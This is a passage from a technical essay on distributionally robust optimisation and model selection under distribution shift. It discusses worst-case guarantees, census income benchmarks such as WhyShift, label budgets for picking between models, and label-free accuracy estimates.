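|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

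DRO picks 0.6 because 0.6 has the lower worst-case loss. But no prediction could get below 0.25 on the noisy target, so DRO's choice adds 0.21 to the loss on the steady target and lowers the loss on the noisy one by 0.03.

Minimising the largest regret can also go wrong. Agarwal and Zhang describe one model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two targets, and another with losses of slightly more than 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Most people would choose the second model, because its loss on the second target is much lower. But a third model has no loss on the first target and a loss of 1 on the second, so the largest regret is 0.5 for the first model and slightly more than 0.5 for the second. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the first model, whereas DRO more sensibly favours the second.

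### The argument for a single winner

The usual argument for calling a method generally best has four premises:

1. The method did best on the tested targets.
2. Those targets represent the ones that matter.
3. The summary behind "best" matches what the user wants.
4. The lead does not come from tuning or the base model.

A benchmark can establish the first premise by itself, given enough test records and several training samples, but with few targets it establishes very little. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), the goal in the standard definition of domain generalisation is a low loss on one unseen test domain. A method can achieve that and still do badly on another.

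The choice of domains can also determine whether robustness seems to matter. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) varies the domains of Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of digits whose colour is linked to the label in opposite ways in different domains. When a domain with the usual link was added, existing methods still had a worst-domain accuracy far from their median, but the two were much closer when the added domain had the reversed link. A method built for the worst case would have been much less useful in that version of the benchmark.

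### Why fifty states are not fifty trials

Suppose a method trained on Californian data beats its rival in 45 of 50 states. This is weaker evidence than 45 wins in 50 independent trials, because all 50 results depend on the same training sample. They also all measure a departure from California, so a method that happens to suit some peculiarity of Californian data could benefit repeatedly. The states also share federal laws, large employers and a census survey. In WhyShift, DRO's lead over the plain neural network on Californian income data hardly ever reappeared with other sources.

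Still, someone who has only Californian data and wants to use one model across the US can defend the premise. For that person the 50 targets are the whole population of interest, so it does not matter that they represent other populations poorly. The premise fails when researchers extend the conclusion to other sources, countries or years.

To justify such an extension, researchers could draw the targets at random from a population they have defined. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over possible targets, such as all the hospitals in a country. A model's loss $R_e(f)$ on a randomly drawn target $e$ is then a random quantity, and its $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest $t$ for which

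$$\Pr_{e\sim\mathcal D}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the model has a loss of at most $t$ on 90 per cent of targets. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the loss on the median target, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case loss, ignoring targets that have no chance of occurring.

Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, labelling data from them, training a model for the desired $\alpha$ and deploying it in every US hospital. The model should then succeed in about a fraction $\alpha$ of them. They concede that independent targets are rare in practice, because hospitals share funders and service providers, for example. Random selection largely solves this problem for a fixed list of hospitals, since the draws are random even if the hospitals resemble each other. It does not help with hospitals that open later.

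A separate random sample of test targets would support precise claims. If a model's loss stays below some limit in all $n$ sampled targets, we can be 95 per cent confident that it does so in at least a share $0.05^{1/n}$ of the population. That share is 55 per cent for 5 targets, 94 per cent for 50 and 99 per cent for 299. If one model beats another in 40 of 50 random targets, the 95 per cent interval for its share of wins in the population runs from about 66 to 90 per cent. But without further assumptions, no sample can bound the loss in the worst unsampled target.

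### Whose aim the summary serves

A hospital that buys a risk score cares about performance on its own patients. A ministry that uses one model in every region may want high mean performance across regions, weighted by population, while a vendor that guarantees a minimum accuracy needs good worst-case performance. A mean rank serves none of these aims well because it ignores how much the methods differ in performance.

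Eastwood and colleagues developed a training method called EQRM, which estimates the chosen quantile from the losses on the training domains and minimises it. They tested it on a molecule dataset with 43,793 test domains. Ordinary training had a slightly lower mean loss than EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ (0.051 versus 0.053), but a much higher loss on the worst domain (16.04 versus 7.16). The domains contain only 3.6 samples on average, so one badly predicted molecule could account for much of the worst-domain difference.

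Sometimes the choice of summary hardly matters. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera is a domain, the same version of EQRM had a lower mean loss than ordinary training (0.99 compared with 1.31) and a lower loss on the worst of the 48 test cameras (3.55 compared with 5.25). Its loss was also lower at every other quantile Eastwood and colleagues report, except for the easiest camera, so users with very different aims would prefer it to ordinary training.

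The results are less clear about how to set $\alpha$. Of the five versions of EQRM, only those with $\alpha$ at 0.90 and 0.99 did best at the quantile they targeted. The version targeting the median had a median loss of 0.68, higher than the 0.63 for the version targeting the 90th percentile.

### Who gets credit for the lead

Liu and colleagues found that the base model can matter more than the ambiguity set, so a robust neural network that beats other neural networks may still lose to boosted trees. Earlier, Gardner and colleagues tested more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets and found that tree-based methods did well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. For images, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* raises a similar concern about pre-trained weights, which the standard definition of the problem omits. If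 two methods start from different pre-trained networks, we can't tell whether one does better because of its learning method or its starting point.

A user who adopts the whole package of objective, base model and settings can reasonably choose the more accurate package, whatever makes it more accurate. But that accuracy doesn't show that the package's robust objective is generally best, because its lead could disappear if a rival had the same base model or tuning budget.

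### One profile with two right answers

No single model can be as accurate as possible on every target if people with the same recorded features have different outcome rates in different targets, and a better benchmark would not change this. Suppose such people have a positive outcome 80 per cent of the time in one target and 30 per cent of the time in another. Predicting "positive" is more accurate in the first target (80 per cent against 20), while predicting "negative" is more accurate in the second (70 per cent against 30). A fixed model that sees only these features has to treat both groups alike, so it will be less accurate than possible in at least one target.

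Hedging doesn't solve this. A model that tossed a coin for these people would be right half the time in both targets. That is the highest worst-case accuracy available, but it is 30 points below the best prediction in the first target and 20 points below it in the second. Probability forecasts have the same problem. Under squared error, the best forecast is 80 per cent for the first target and 30 per cent for the second, but the forecast with the lowest worst-case loss is 50 per cent.

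The loss in accuracy depends on how common the profile is. If it covers 5 per cent of the second target, predicting "positive" lowers overall accuracy there by 2 points. If the chance of a positive outcome fell only from 80 to 60 per cent, "positive" would remain the more accurate prediction in both targets.

In this example, one method can still be the most accurate on both targets. This can happen if every method in the benchmark predicts "positive" for this profile, because they all then lose the same accuracy on the second target.

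### What DRO promises

Defenders of robust methods can object that average rank tests something DRO never promised. For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\mathcal R(\theta)$ be its highest expected loss over the ambiguity set $\mathcal P(P)$. By definition,

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]\le\mathcal R(\theta)\quad\text{for every }Q\in\mathcal P(P).$$

DRO aims to find the model with the smallest $\mathcal R(\theta)$. If it succeeds, the model's loss stays below a known ceiling on every target in the set, and no other model in the same class has a lower ceiling. This does not imply that the model beats an ordinary one on any particular target, or that a robust neural network beats a tree ensemble.

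For example, suppose a DRO model's loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.60. On 49 of 50 targets its loss is 0.45, while an ordinary model's is 0.40. On the last target the DRO model's loss is 0.58 and the ordinary model's is 0.90. The DRO model stays below 0.60 on every target and avoids the one very bad result, but its mean rank is 1.98 out of 2, almost the worst possible.

How useful the ceiling is depends on which populations the set includes. Duchi and colleagues' version of DRO covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source, provided that $P(Y|X)$ stays fixed. If a model is wrong about 20 per cent of people whatever their features, its error is 20 per cent in each of these subpopulations. If the set also allows $P(Y|X)$ to change and $\alpha$ is 0.1, it includes a subpopulation made up entirely of the model's mistakes, so the ceiling on the error rate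 is 100 per cent. Every model that is wrong about at least a tenth of the source has this same useless ceiling.

In practice, DRO usually minimises a smoother loss whose value can still differ between such models. The ceiling then applies to that loss, whereas benchmarks usually rank methods by accuracy. With the logarithmic loss, each wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.69, so a ceiling of 0.5 on the average loss guarantees only an error rate of at most 72 per cent.

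A larger set covers more targets but gives a weaker guarantee. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, point out that if even a small fraction of the data can change arbitrarily, the worst-case loss can be infinite unless the data or the loss is strongly restricted. Sets that are broad but not unlimited can still lead a method to optimize for implausible populations, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020) gives as a reason to build more realistic sets.

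Group DRO uses a much smaller set, containing only mixtures of the groups in the training data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they had, and the mixture may change as doctors change which tests they order. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group.

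Researchers can also narrow the set with unlabelled target records. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses them to account for the target's feature distribution, so only $P(Y|X)$ remains uncertain.

### How to test the promise

A first test needs only held-out source data. For CVaR-DRO with $\alpha=0.1$, the ceiling is roughly the average loss over the tenth of records with the highest losses. The test compares this average for the robust model and an ordinary model built on the same base model. If the robust model's average is not lower, its training has failed at its own objective, and the claim fails regardless of the results on real targets.

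The next test compares the two models' highest loss across real targets that plausibly lie in the set. A loss clearly above the ceiling on a target inside the set would count against the guarantee, or show that the source sample was too small to estimate the ceiling. Sample size matters more when the set is wide. For their regret-based method, Agarwal and Zhang prove a bound with an error term proportional to $B/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training records and $B$ is the largest factor by which any kind of record can become more common. Doubling $B$ therefore requires four times as many records to keep this term the same.

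Most published comparisons test something else. On five image datasets from DomainBed, Eastwood and colleagues report an average accuracy of 60.9 per cent for Group DRO and 63.3 for ordinary training (ERM), with Group DRO behind on every dataset. These figures are averages over test domains, so they are evidence against using Group DRO for average accuracy but don't show much about its worst case. The iWildCam results are more relevant, and Group DRO did worse there too, with a loss of 5.54 on the worst test camera compared with 5.25 for ordinary training. But the test cameras were new, and Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training cameras.

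### When a real target lies outside the set

In Colored MNIST, the target lies outside the set. In the version used by Eastwood and colleagues, colour indicates the right label 80 per cent of the time in one training group and 90 per cent in the other, while shape does so 75 per cent of the time everywhere. Colour is therefore more reliable than shape in every mixture of the two groups, so minimising the worst group's loss favours relying on colour. In the target, however, colour indicates the right label only 10 per cent of the time. Group DRO reached 29.0 per cent accuracy there, barely better than the 27.9 per cent from ordinary training, while a network trained on grey digits reached 72.1 per cent.

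EQRM reached 71.4 per cent from the same training groups. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it favours models whose loss is the same in every group, so the model it learns relies more on shape. This works because shape is as reliable in the target as in the training groups. Two training groups cannot guarantee that, so EQRM still needs an assumption about what stays stable, in place of Group DRO's assumption about mixtures.

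Puerto Rico is almost certainly outside the set for the Group DRO models in WhyShift, which treat Californian men and women as the groups. Puerto Rico has only 10.6 per cent high earners, and a mixture of the two groups could match that only if the share among Californian men or women were that low. Since California has 41.1 per cent high earners overall and about as many men as women, about 72 per cent of the other sex would then have to be high earners.

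A set that contains every subpopulation of at least a share $\alpha$, with outcomes free to vary, includes the target if and only if no combination of features and outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the target as in the source. Suppose the profile from the earlier example is equally common in both populations, but positive outcomes for it fall from 80 per cent in the source to 30 per cent in the target. Negative cases with this profile are then 3.5 times as common in the target, which is within the limit of 10 for $\alpha=0.1$ but above the limit of 2 for $\alpha=0.5$. A set that keeps $P(Y|X)$ fixed would not include the target for any value of $\alpha$.

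Unlabelled target records can show that a target lies outside such a set, because a profile may be too common for the set whatever the outcomes are. Showing that the target lies inside also requires the outcomes. Liu and colleagues suggest that DRO's results could be uneven because these sets are built without any information about the target.

### Which claims survive a reversal

If two methods clearly change places between even one pair of targets, neither is best everywhere. Neither should be called "best" without qualification either, because users cannot tell which kind of target they have. More specific claims can still be true. Although A and B change places in the opening table, A still has the highest mean and B the best worst case. A reversal also doesn't refute a claim about a stated class of shifts if one of the two targets lies outside that class.

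The income results support one such claim, that Group DRO improved the worst-state accuracy of neural networks trained on Californian data. It ranks far above the plain neural network on the worst target. This does not show that the ambiguity set was the reason, because Puerto Rico and probably many other states lie outside it. Another training sample might also give a different result.

Narrowing a claim can also make it meaningless if researchers define the class of shifts after seeing the results, because they can pick one in which their method wins. They should therefore define the class before testing, in terms that users can check for their own target population, such as "no occupation is more than three times as common as in the source".

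## Choosing a learner for a particular target

The choice of method depends mostly on what data the user has from the target. With labelled records, the user can compare the candidate models directly. With only unlabelled records, the user can see where the models disagree but not which is right. A user with no target data has to rely on how the methods performed elsewhere. In every case, it helps to choose the metric first, since always predicting a low income gives the highest accuracy in Puerto Rico but is useless for finding high earners.

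### How many labels it takes to pick the better of two models

Suppose a user labels $n$ random target records and picks the model that gets more of them right. If the disagreement rate is $\rho$ and the true accuracy gap is $\Delta$, the user picks the better model with 95 per cent probability when the gap is 1.645 times its standard error, which requires

$$n\approx 1.645^2\,\frac{\rho-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

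With 10 per cent disagreement and a gap of 1.6 points, as in the two-region example, this comes to about 1,050 labels.

Most of those labels are wasted on records where the models agree. The user can see where the models disagree before labelling anything, so it is cheaper to label a random sample of the disputed cases only. The number needed is then

$$m\approx 1.645^2\,\frac{1-\delta^2}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta=\frac{\Delta}{\rho},$$

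where $\delta$ is the better model's lead within the disputed cases. In the example $\delta$ is 0.16, so about 100 labels are enough. Finding 100 disputed cases takes about 1,000 unlabelled records.

| True gap | Models disagree on | Random labels | Labels on disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 2,700 | 270 |
| 1.6 points | 10% | 1,050 | 100 |
| 5 points | 10% | 105 | 9 |
| 1 point | 20% | 5,400 | 1,080 |
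| 5 points | 20% | 215 | 40 |

The user doesn't know the true gap in accuracy in advance, but when the gap is hard to detect, choosing the wrong model loses little accuracy. Whatever the gap, the expected loss from a wrong choice is at most about $0.17\sqrt{\rho/n}$. If the models disagree on 10 per cent of cases ($\rho = 0.1$), this limit is 0.4 percentage points with 200 random labels ($n = 200$) and 0.12 points if all 200 labels are on disputed cases.

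Picking a model takes fewer labels than showing that it is better. If the true gap between two models is 1.6 points, the user would need about 3,050 labels on random cases, or about 300 on cases where the two models disagree, to have an 80 per cent chance that the 95 per cent interval for the gap excludes zero.

Labelling only the cases where two models disagree cannot reveal mistakes that both make. If both wrongly predict a high income for the same Puerto Ricans, the user will never label those people and may deploy a model less accurate than a constant rule predicting a low income for everyone. Starting with a small random sample and including the constant rule among the candidates helps avoid this. XGBoost probably predicts a high income for about a third of Puerto Ricans, so it disagrees with the constant rule on those cases and is almost 18 points less accurate. About 26 random labels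 would be enough to pick the constant rule with 95 per cent probability. Random labels are also needed for scores such as F1, which depend on the cases where the models agree.

### Many candidates and few labels

These numbers apply to two models. Suppose instead there are 22 models, any two of which disagree on 10 per cent of cases, and one is 1.6 points more accurate than each of the others. With 1,050 random labels, the best model scores highest only about 65 per cent of the time, because any of the other 21 might score higher by chance. Raising that to 95 per cent again would take about 3,100 labels. With only 100 labels, the top scorer among 22 equally good models would typically score about 4 points above their average, so its score is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

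The simplest remedy is to shorten the list of methods before labelling, for example to a tuned tree ensemble, logistic regression and one robust method, and to use separate labels for tuning and for the final estimate. Tuning on target labels helped DRO and tree ensembles in Puerto Rico.

Another remedy is to use the models' predictions to choose which cases to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, CODA. It adds up the predicted probabilities of all the candidates to give every case a provisional label, then uses these labels to make an initial estimate of how often each model confuses one outcome with another. From that it calculates the probability that each model is the best. It then selects the case whose true label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, updates its estimates once that case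 is labeled, and repeats.

On 26 image and text tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80 per cent of the time. It clearly beat earlier methods on 18 tasks. These low label counts are compatible with the table above, because any model within a point of the best counted as a success, so CODA did not have to separate models closer than that.

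Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) tested one of those earlier methods, Model Selector, on more than 1,500 pre-trained models in *All models are wrong, some are useful*. In the most favourable cases, it needed 94 per cent fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model, and 72 per cent fewer to find one within a point of the best. As Kay and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies a model's probability of being the best by a fixed factor each time the model gets a label right. If all models get a case right, their relative probabilities stay the same, so here too the useful labels are on cases where the models disagree.

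Neither test used census data, and CODA's starting point could be a disadvantage with such data. More than half of the WhyShift methods are versions of XGBoost, so the provisional labels for Puerto Rico would probably include far too many high earners. True labels would correct this, but the user might need more of them than the published tests did.

### What unlabelled target records can show

If the user has only the features of people in the target, the first thing to calculate is how often the two models disagree, because their accuracies can't differ by more than that. If they disagree on only 1 per cent of people, the user can choose the model that is cheaper or easier to explain. The user can also compare the features with those in the source to see how far the mix of people differs, and whether the target contains kinds of people that the source lacks.

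Unlabelled target data cannot show whether people with the same features have different outcomes in the two populations. Tasche (2026) states in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that, without any assumption about the shift, it is not feasible to meaningfully predict the target's outcomes or even their distribution. The estimator of Y|X-shift in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) accordingly requires labelled samples from both populations.

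Methods that estimate target accuracy without labels rely on an assumption, commonly that $P(Y|X)$ stays the same between source and target, according to the overview in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Importance weighting then only has to correct for features associated with larger errors, which *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls "prediction error modifiers". For example, if a model is wrong more often about older patients and the target has more of them, its average error on the source understates its error on the target. The 2022 paper uses importance weighting to estimate how well a lung cancer model built on screening-trial data would perform among everyone in the US eligible for screening.

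*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), uses the model's own confidence instead. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled source data so that the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 80 per cent accurate on the source data, 80 per cent of its source predictions lie above the threshold. If only 74 per cent of its target predictions do, ATC estimates its target accuracy as 74 per cent. This works if the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on the target too.

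Under a pure Y|X-shift, a model's confidence is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the target. The distribution of features is unchanged, so the distribution of the model's confidence is too, and the estimate stays at 80 per cent even if the true accuracy has fallen to 60. Any estimate calculated only from source data and target features, including one that uses importance weighting, will be the same for two targets with the same feature distribution, however much their outcomes differ.

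*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a less restrictive assumption, *sparse joint shift*. The outcome and a few features may change together, while the distribution of the remaining features, given the outcome and those few, stays the same. Under further conditions, this makes the target accuracy identifiable without target labels. The assumption allows some Y|X-shifts, including those caused by strict label shift, because these usually change the distribution of the features too. It would not help with a change in pay that left the distribution of the features unchanged.

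### How well label-free estimates work on census data

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, tested several such estimates for XGBoost on income data like WhyShift's, with shifts between states, Puerto Rico and the years 2014 to 2018. Their own method, EPA, divides each feature and the model's predictions into ten bins each. It then weights the source records as equally as possible while matching the target's share in every bin. EPA uses the model's error on the reweighted source records as its estimate of the error on the target.

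In comparisons where the model's error had risen by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimate was off by 5.5 points on average, and the other three methods' estimates were off by 16 to 19. (Error here is the average distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so it is not directly comparable to the accuracies in WhyShift.) EPA uses no target outcomes, so most of the rise in error must have been predictable from the features alone. This suggests that X-shift mattered more in these comparisons than in most of the large drops in WhyShift.

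Even 5.5 points is more than the gap between most competing methods. The errors for two models might partly cancel, which would make the estimated gap between them more reliable than either accuracy estimate, but Amoukou and colleagues tested only one kind of model and did not test a ranking. They also prove a bound on the estimation error that includes the combined source and target error of the best single model for both populations. They warn that when no model does well on both, neither EPA nor any other reweighting can be expected to estimate accurately.

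Kay and colleagues are more pessimistic about choosing models without labels. They cite studies in which the usual label-free scores correlated weakly or even negatively with target accuracy.

A label-free estimate is still useful if the user also asks how large a Y|X-shift would overturn it. If importance weighting puts $f$ ahead of $g$ by 1.6 points and the two disagree on 10 per cent of cases, $f$ should be right in 58 per cent of the disputed cases. It loses this lead if a net 8 per cent of the disputed outcomes, or 0.8 per cent of the whole target, change in $g$'s favour. A 5-point lead would disappear if 2.5 per cent of the whole target changed in this way. Someone who knows the target may be able to judge whether a change of that size is likely. If it is, the easiest way to find out whether it has happened is to label a few dozen of the disputed cases.

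### Choosing with no target data

A user who knows nothing about the target can choose a method only by its record on other populations. The user should decide in advance which past targets are plausible stand-ins for the new one and what counts as a good record. For a single unknown target, the largest regret over past targets is often a better criterion than mean accuracy.

A company that sells a risk score and has data from eight hospitals could treat each hospital in turn as the target, train every method on the other seven and record each method's regret. The results may not predict which method will do best at the next hospital. Zaveri tested rules that use differences between source domains to choose a method's settings and found no reliable gain on new targets.

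Zaveri's preliminary experiments show how easy it is to mistake progress on such a criterion for progress on the target. A more elaborate search found settings that scored better on the left-out source domains than those found by random search, but the criterion became no better at choosing settings for the target. After seeing the results, Zaveri also tried weighting the average three times as heavily as the minimum, instead of equally. Compared with ordinary validation, this raised target accuracy by 0.31 points on the PACS images (interval −0.70 to 1.43) and lowered it by 0.41 points on the product reviews. Trying several criteria and keeping the one that favours the preferred method would be even worse.

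The user should keep a well-tuned ordinary model, such as boosted trees, as the default and replace it only for a clear improvement. If the largest regret over the eight hospitals is 2.5 points for a robust method and 3.0 for the default, the half-point difference could easily be due to chance in the test samples. Largest regrets of 3 points for the robust method and 9 for the default would be a better reason to switch, particularly if the default's bad result came from a hospital similar to the next customer.

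Researchers who compare learning methods across target populations should publish every method's score on every target, along with the number of test records. Readers can then give more weight to the targets that resemble their own, or apply a different criterion.

### When to change the data instead

The choice of method may also matter less than the data. In Puerto Rico, accuracy dropped by 10 points, and switching from XGBoost to the most accurate of the other methods recovered only about 2 of them.

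Cai and colleagues suggest different remedies for different parts of a drop in performance. If the target has more of the hard cases that were already in the source, reweighting the source may be enough. If the target contains people who were rare or absent in the source, they suggest collecting data on those people. If a large part of the drop comes from a change in Y|X, they suggest collecting new labels from the target or adding features that make the relationship between features and outcome more stable.

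Collecting target labels is more efficient if the researcher knows where the outcomes differ. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used to find the groups with the largest Y|X-shift can guide this. It needs some labelled records from both populations:

1. Train a classifier to tell source records from target records, and use it to weight both samples towards the shared population, as in DISDE. If a kind of person is nine times as common in the target, the weights are 0.9 for source records and 0.1 for target records. Unequal sample sizes need a correction first. With 20,000 source and 4,000 target records, for example, multiply the classifier's odds that a record came from the target by five.
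2. Train one model to predict outcomes from the weighted source records and another from the weighted target records.
3. Fit a shallow decision tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, using the weighted records from both populations.
4. Select the branches of the tree where the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

The selected region depends somewhat on which models are used in step 2. With neural networks instead of XGBoost, the tree again selected well-educated people who work more than about 35 hours a week, but its rules did not use occupation.

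Liu and colleagues then added 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the 20,000 Californian ones and retrained five ordinary methods. Records from the selected region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than records drawn at random. However, this comparison does not count the labels needed to find the region. The researchers had 4,000 records from Puerto Rico for their case study, and anyone with that many labels could train on all of them. The result therefore does not show that the whole procedure needs fewer labels.

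### Adding English proficiency

Liu and colleagues used the selected occupations to infer what the data might be missing. Jobs in management, law and education depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers returned to the census database and added each person's English proficiency to the nine features.

Adding one feature raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4 to 79.7 per cent but hardly changed it in California, where it went from 81.7 to 81.8. The gap between the two shrank from 10.3 points to about 2. All 22 methods improved in Puerto Rico, so adding the feature helped much more than changing the method.

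Liu and colleagues suggest that people with the same features and the same English proficiency have similar chances of a high income in both places. But the new feature could also raise accuracy without making the outcomes any more alike. If Californians with limited English tend to earn less, a model with the feature will predict fewer high incomes in Puerto Rico, where high earners are rare. The improved model is still almost 10 points less accurate than the constant rule.

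The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, although XGBoost's accuracy drops by 9.9 points there and Y|X-shift accounts for 65 per cent of the drop. Language presumably does not explain the difference in incomes between South Dakota and California. Local wages or living costs might, but the researchers did not test this. Adding a feature, like changing the method, may therefore help on one target but not on another.

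Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. It covers one task, one source and two targets. The choice of English proficiency relied on background knowledge that the algorithm did not supply.

Broader evidence supports the value of target labels. Amoukou and colleagues took XGBoost models whose error had risen by 14 to 24 points between census populations and continued training them on new data. Labelled target records improved performance by 27.4 per cent in relative terms. Source records reweighted with EPA improved it by 13.9 per cent, and an extra batch of equally weighted source records improved it by 12.9 per cent, so reweighting added only about one percentage point.

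A user can run a small pilot to find out whether new data would help. For example, they could label 500 random target records, add half to the training data and compare the old and new models on the other half. If the two models disagree on 20 per cent of cases and the true gap between them is 5 points, 250 test records are enough to pick the better one with 95 per cent probability. Detecting a smaller gain would take more labels, but the user would only need to label cases where the models disagree.
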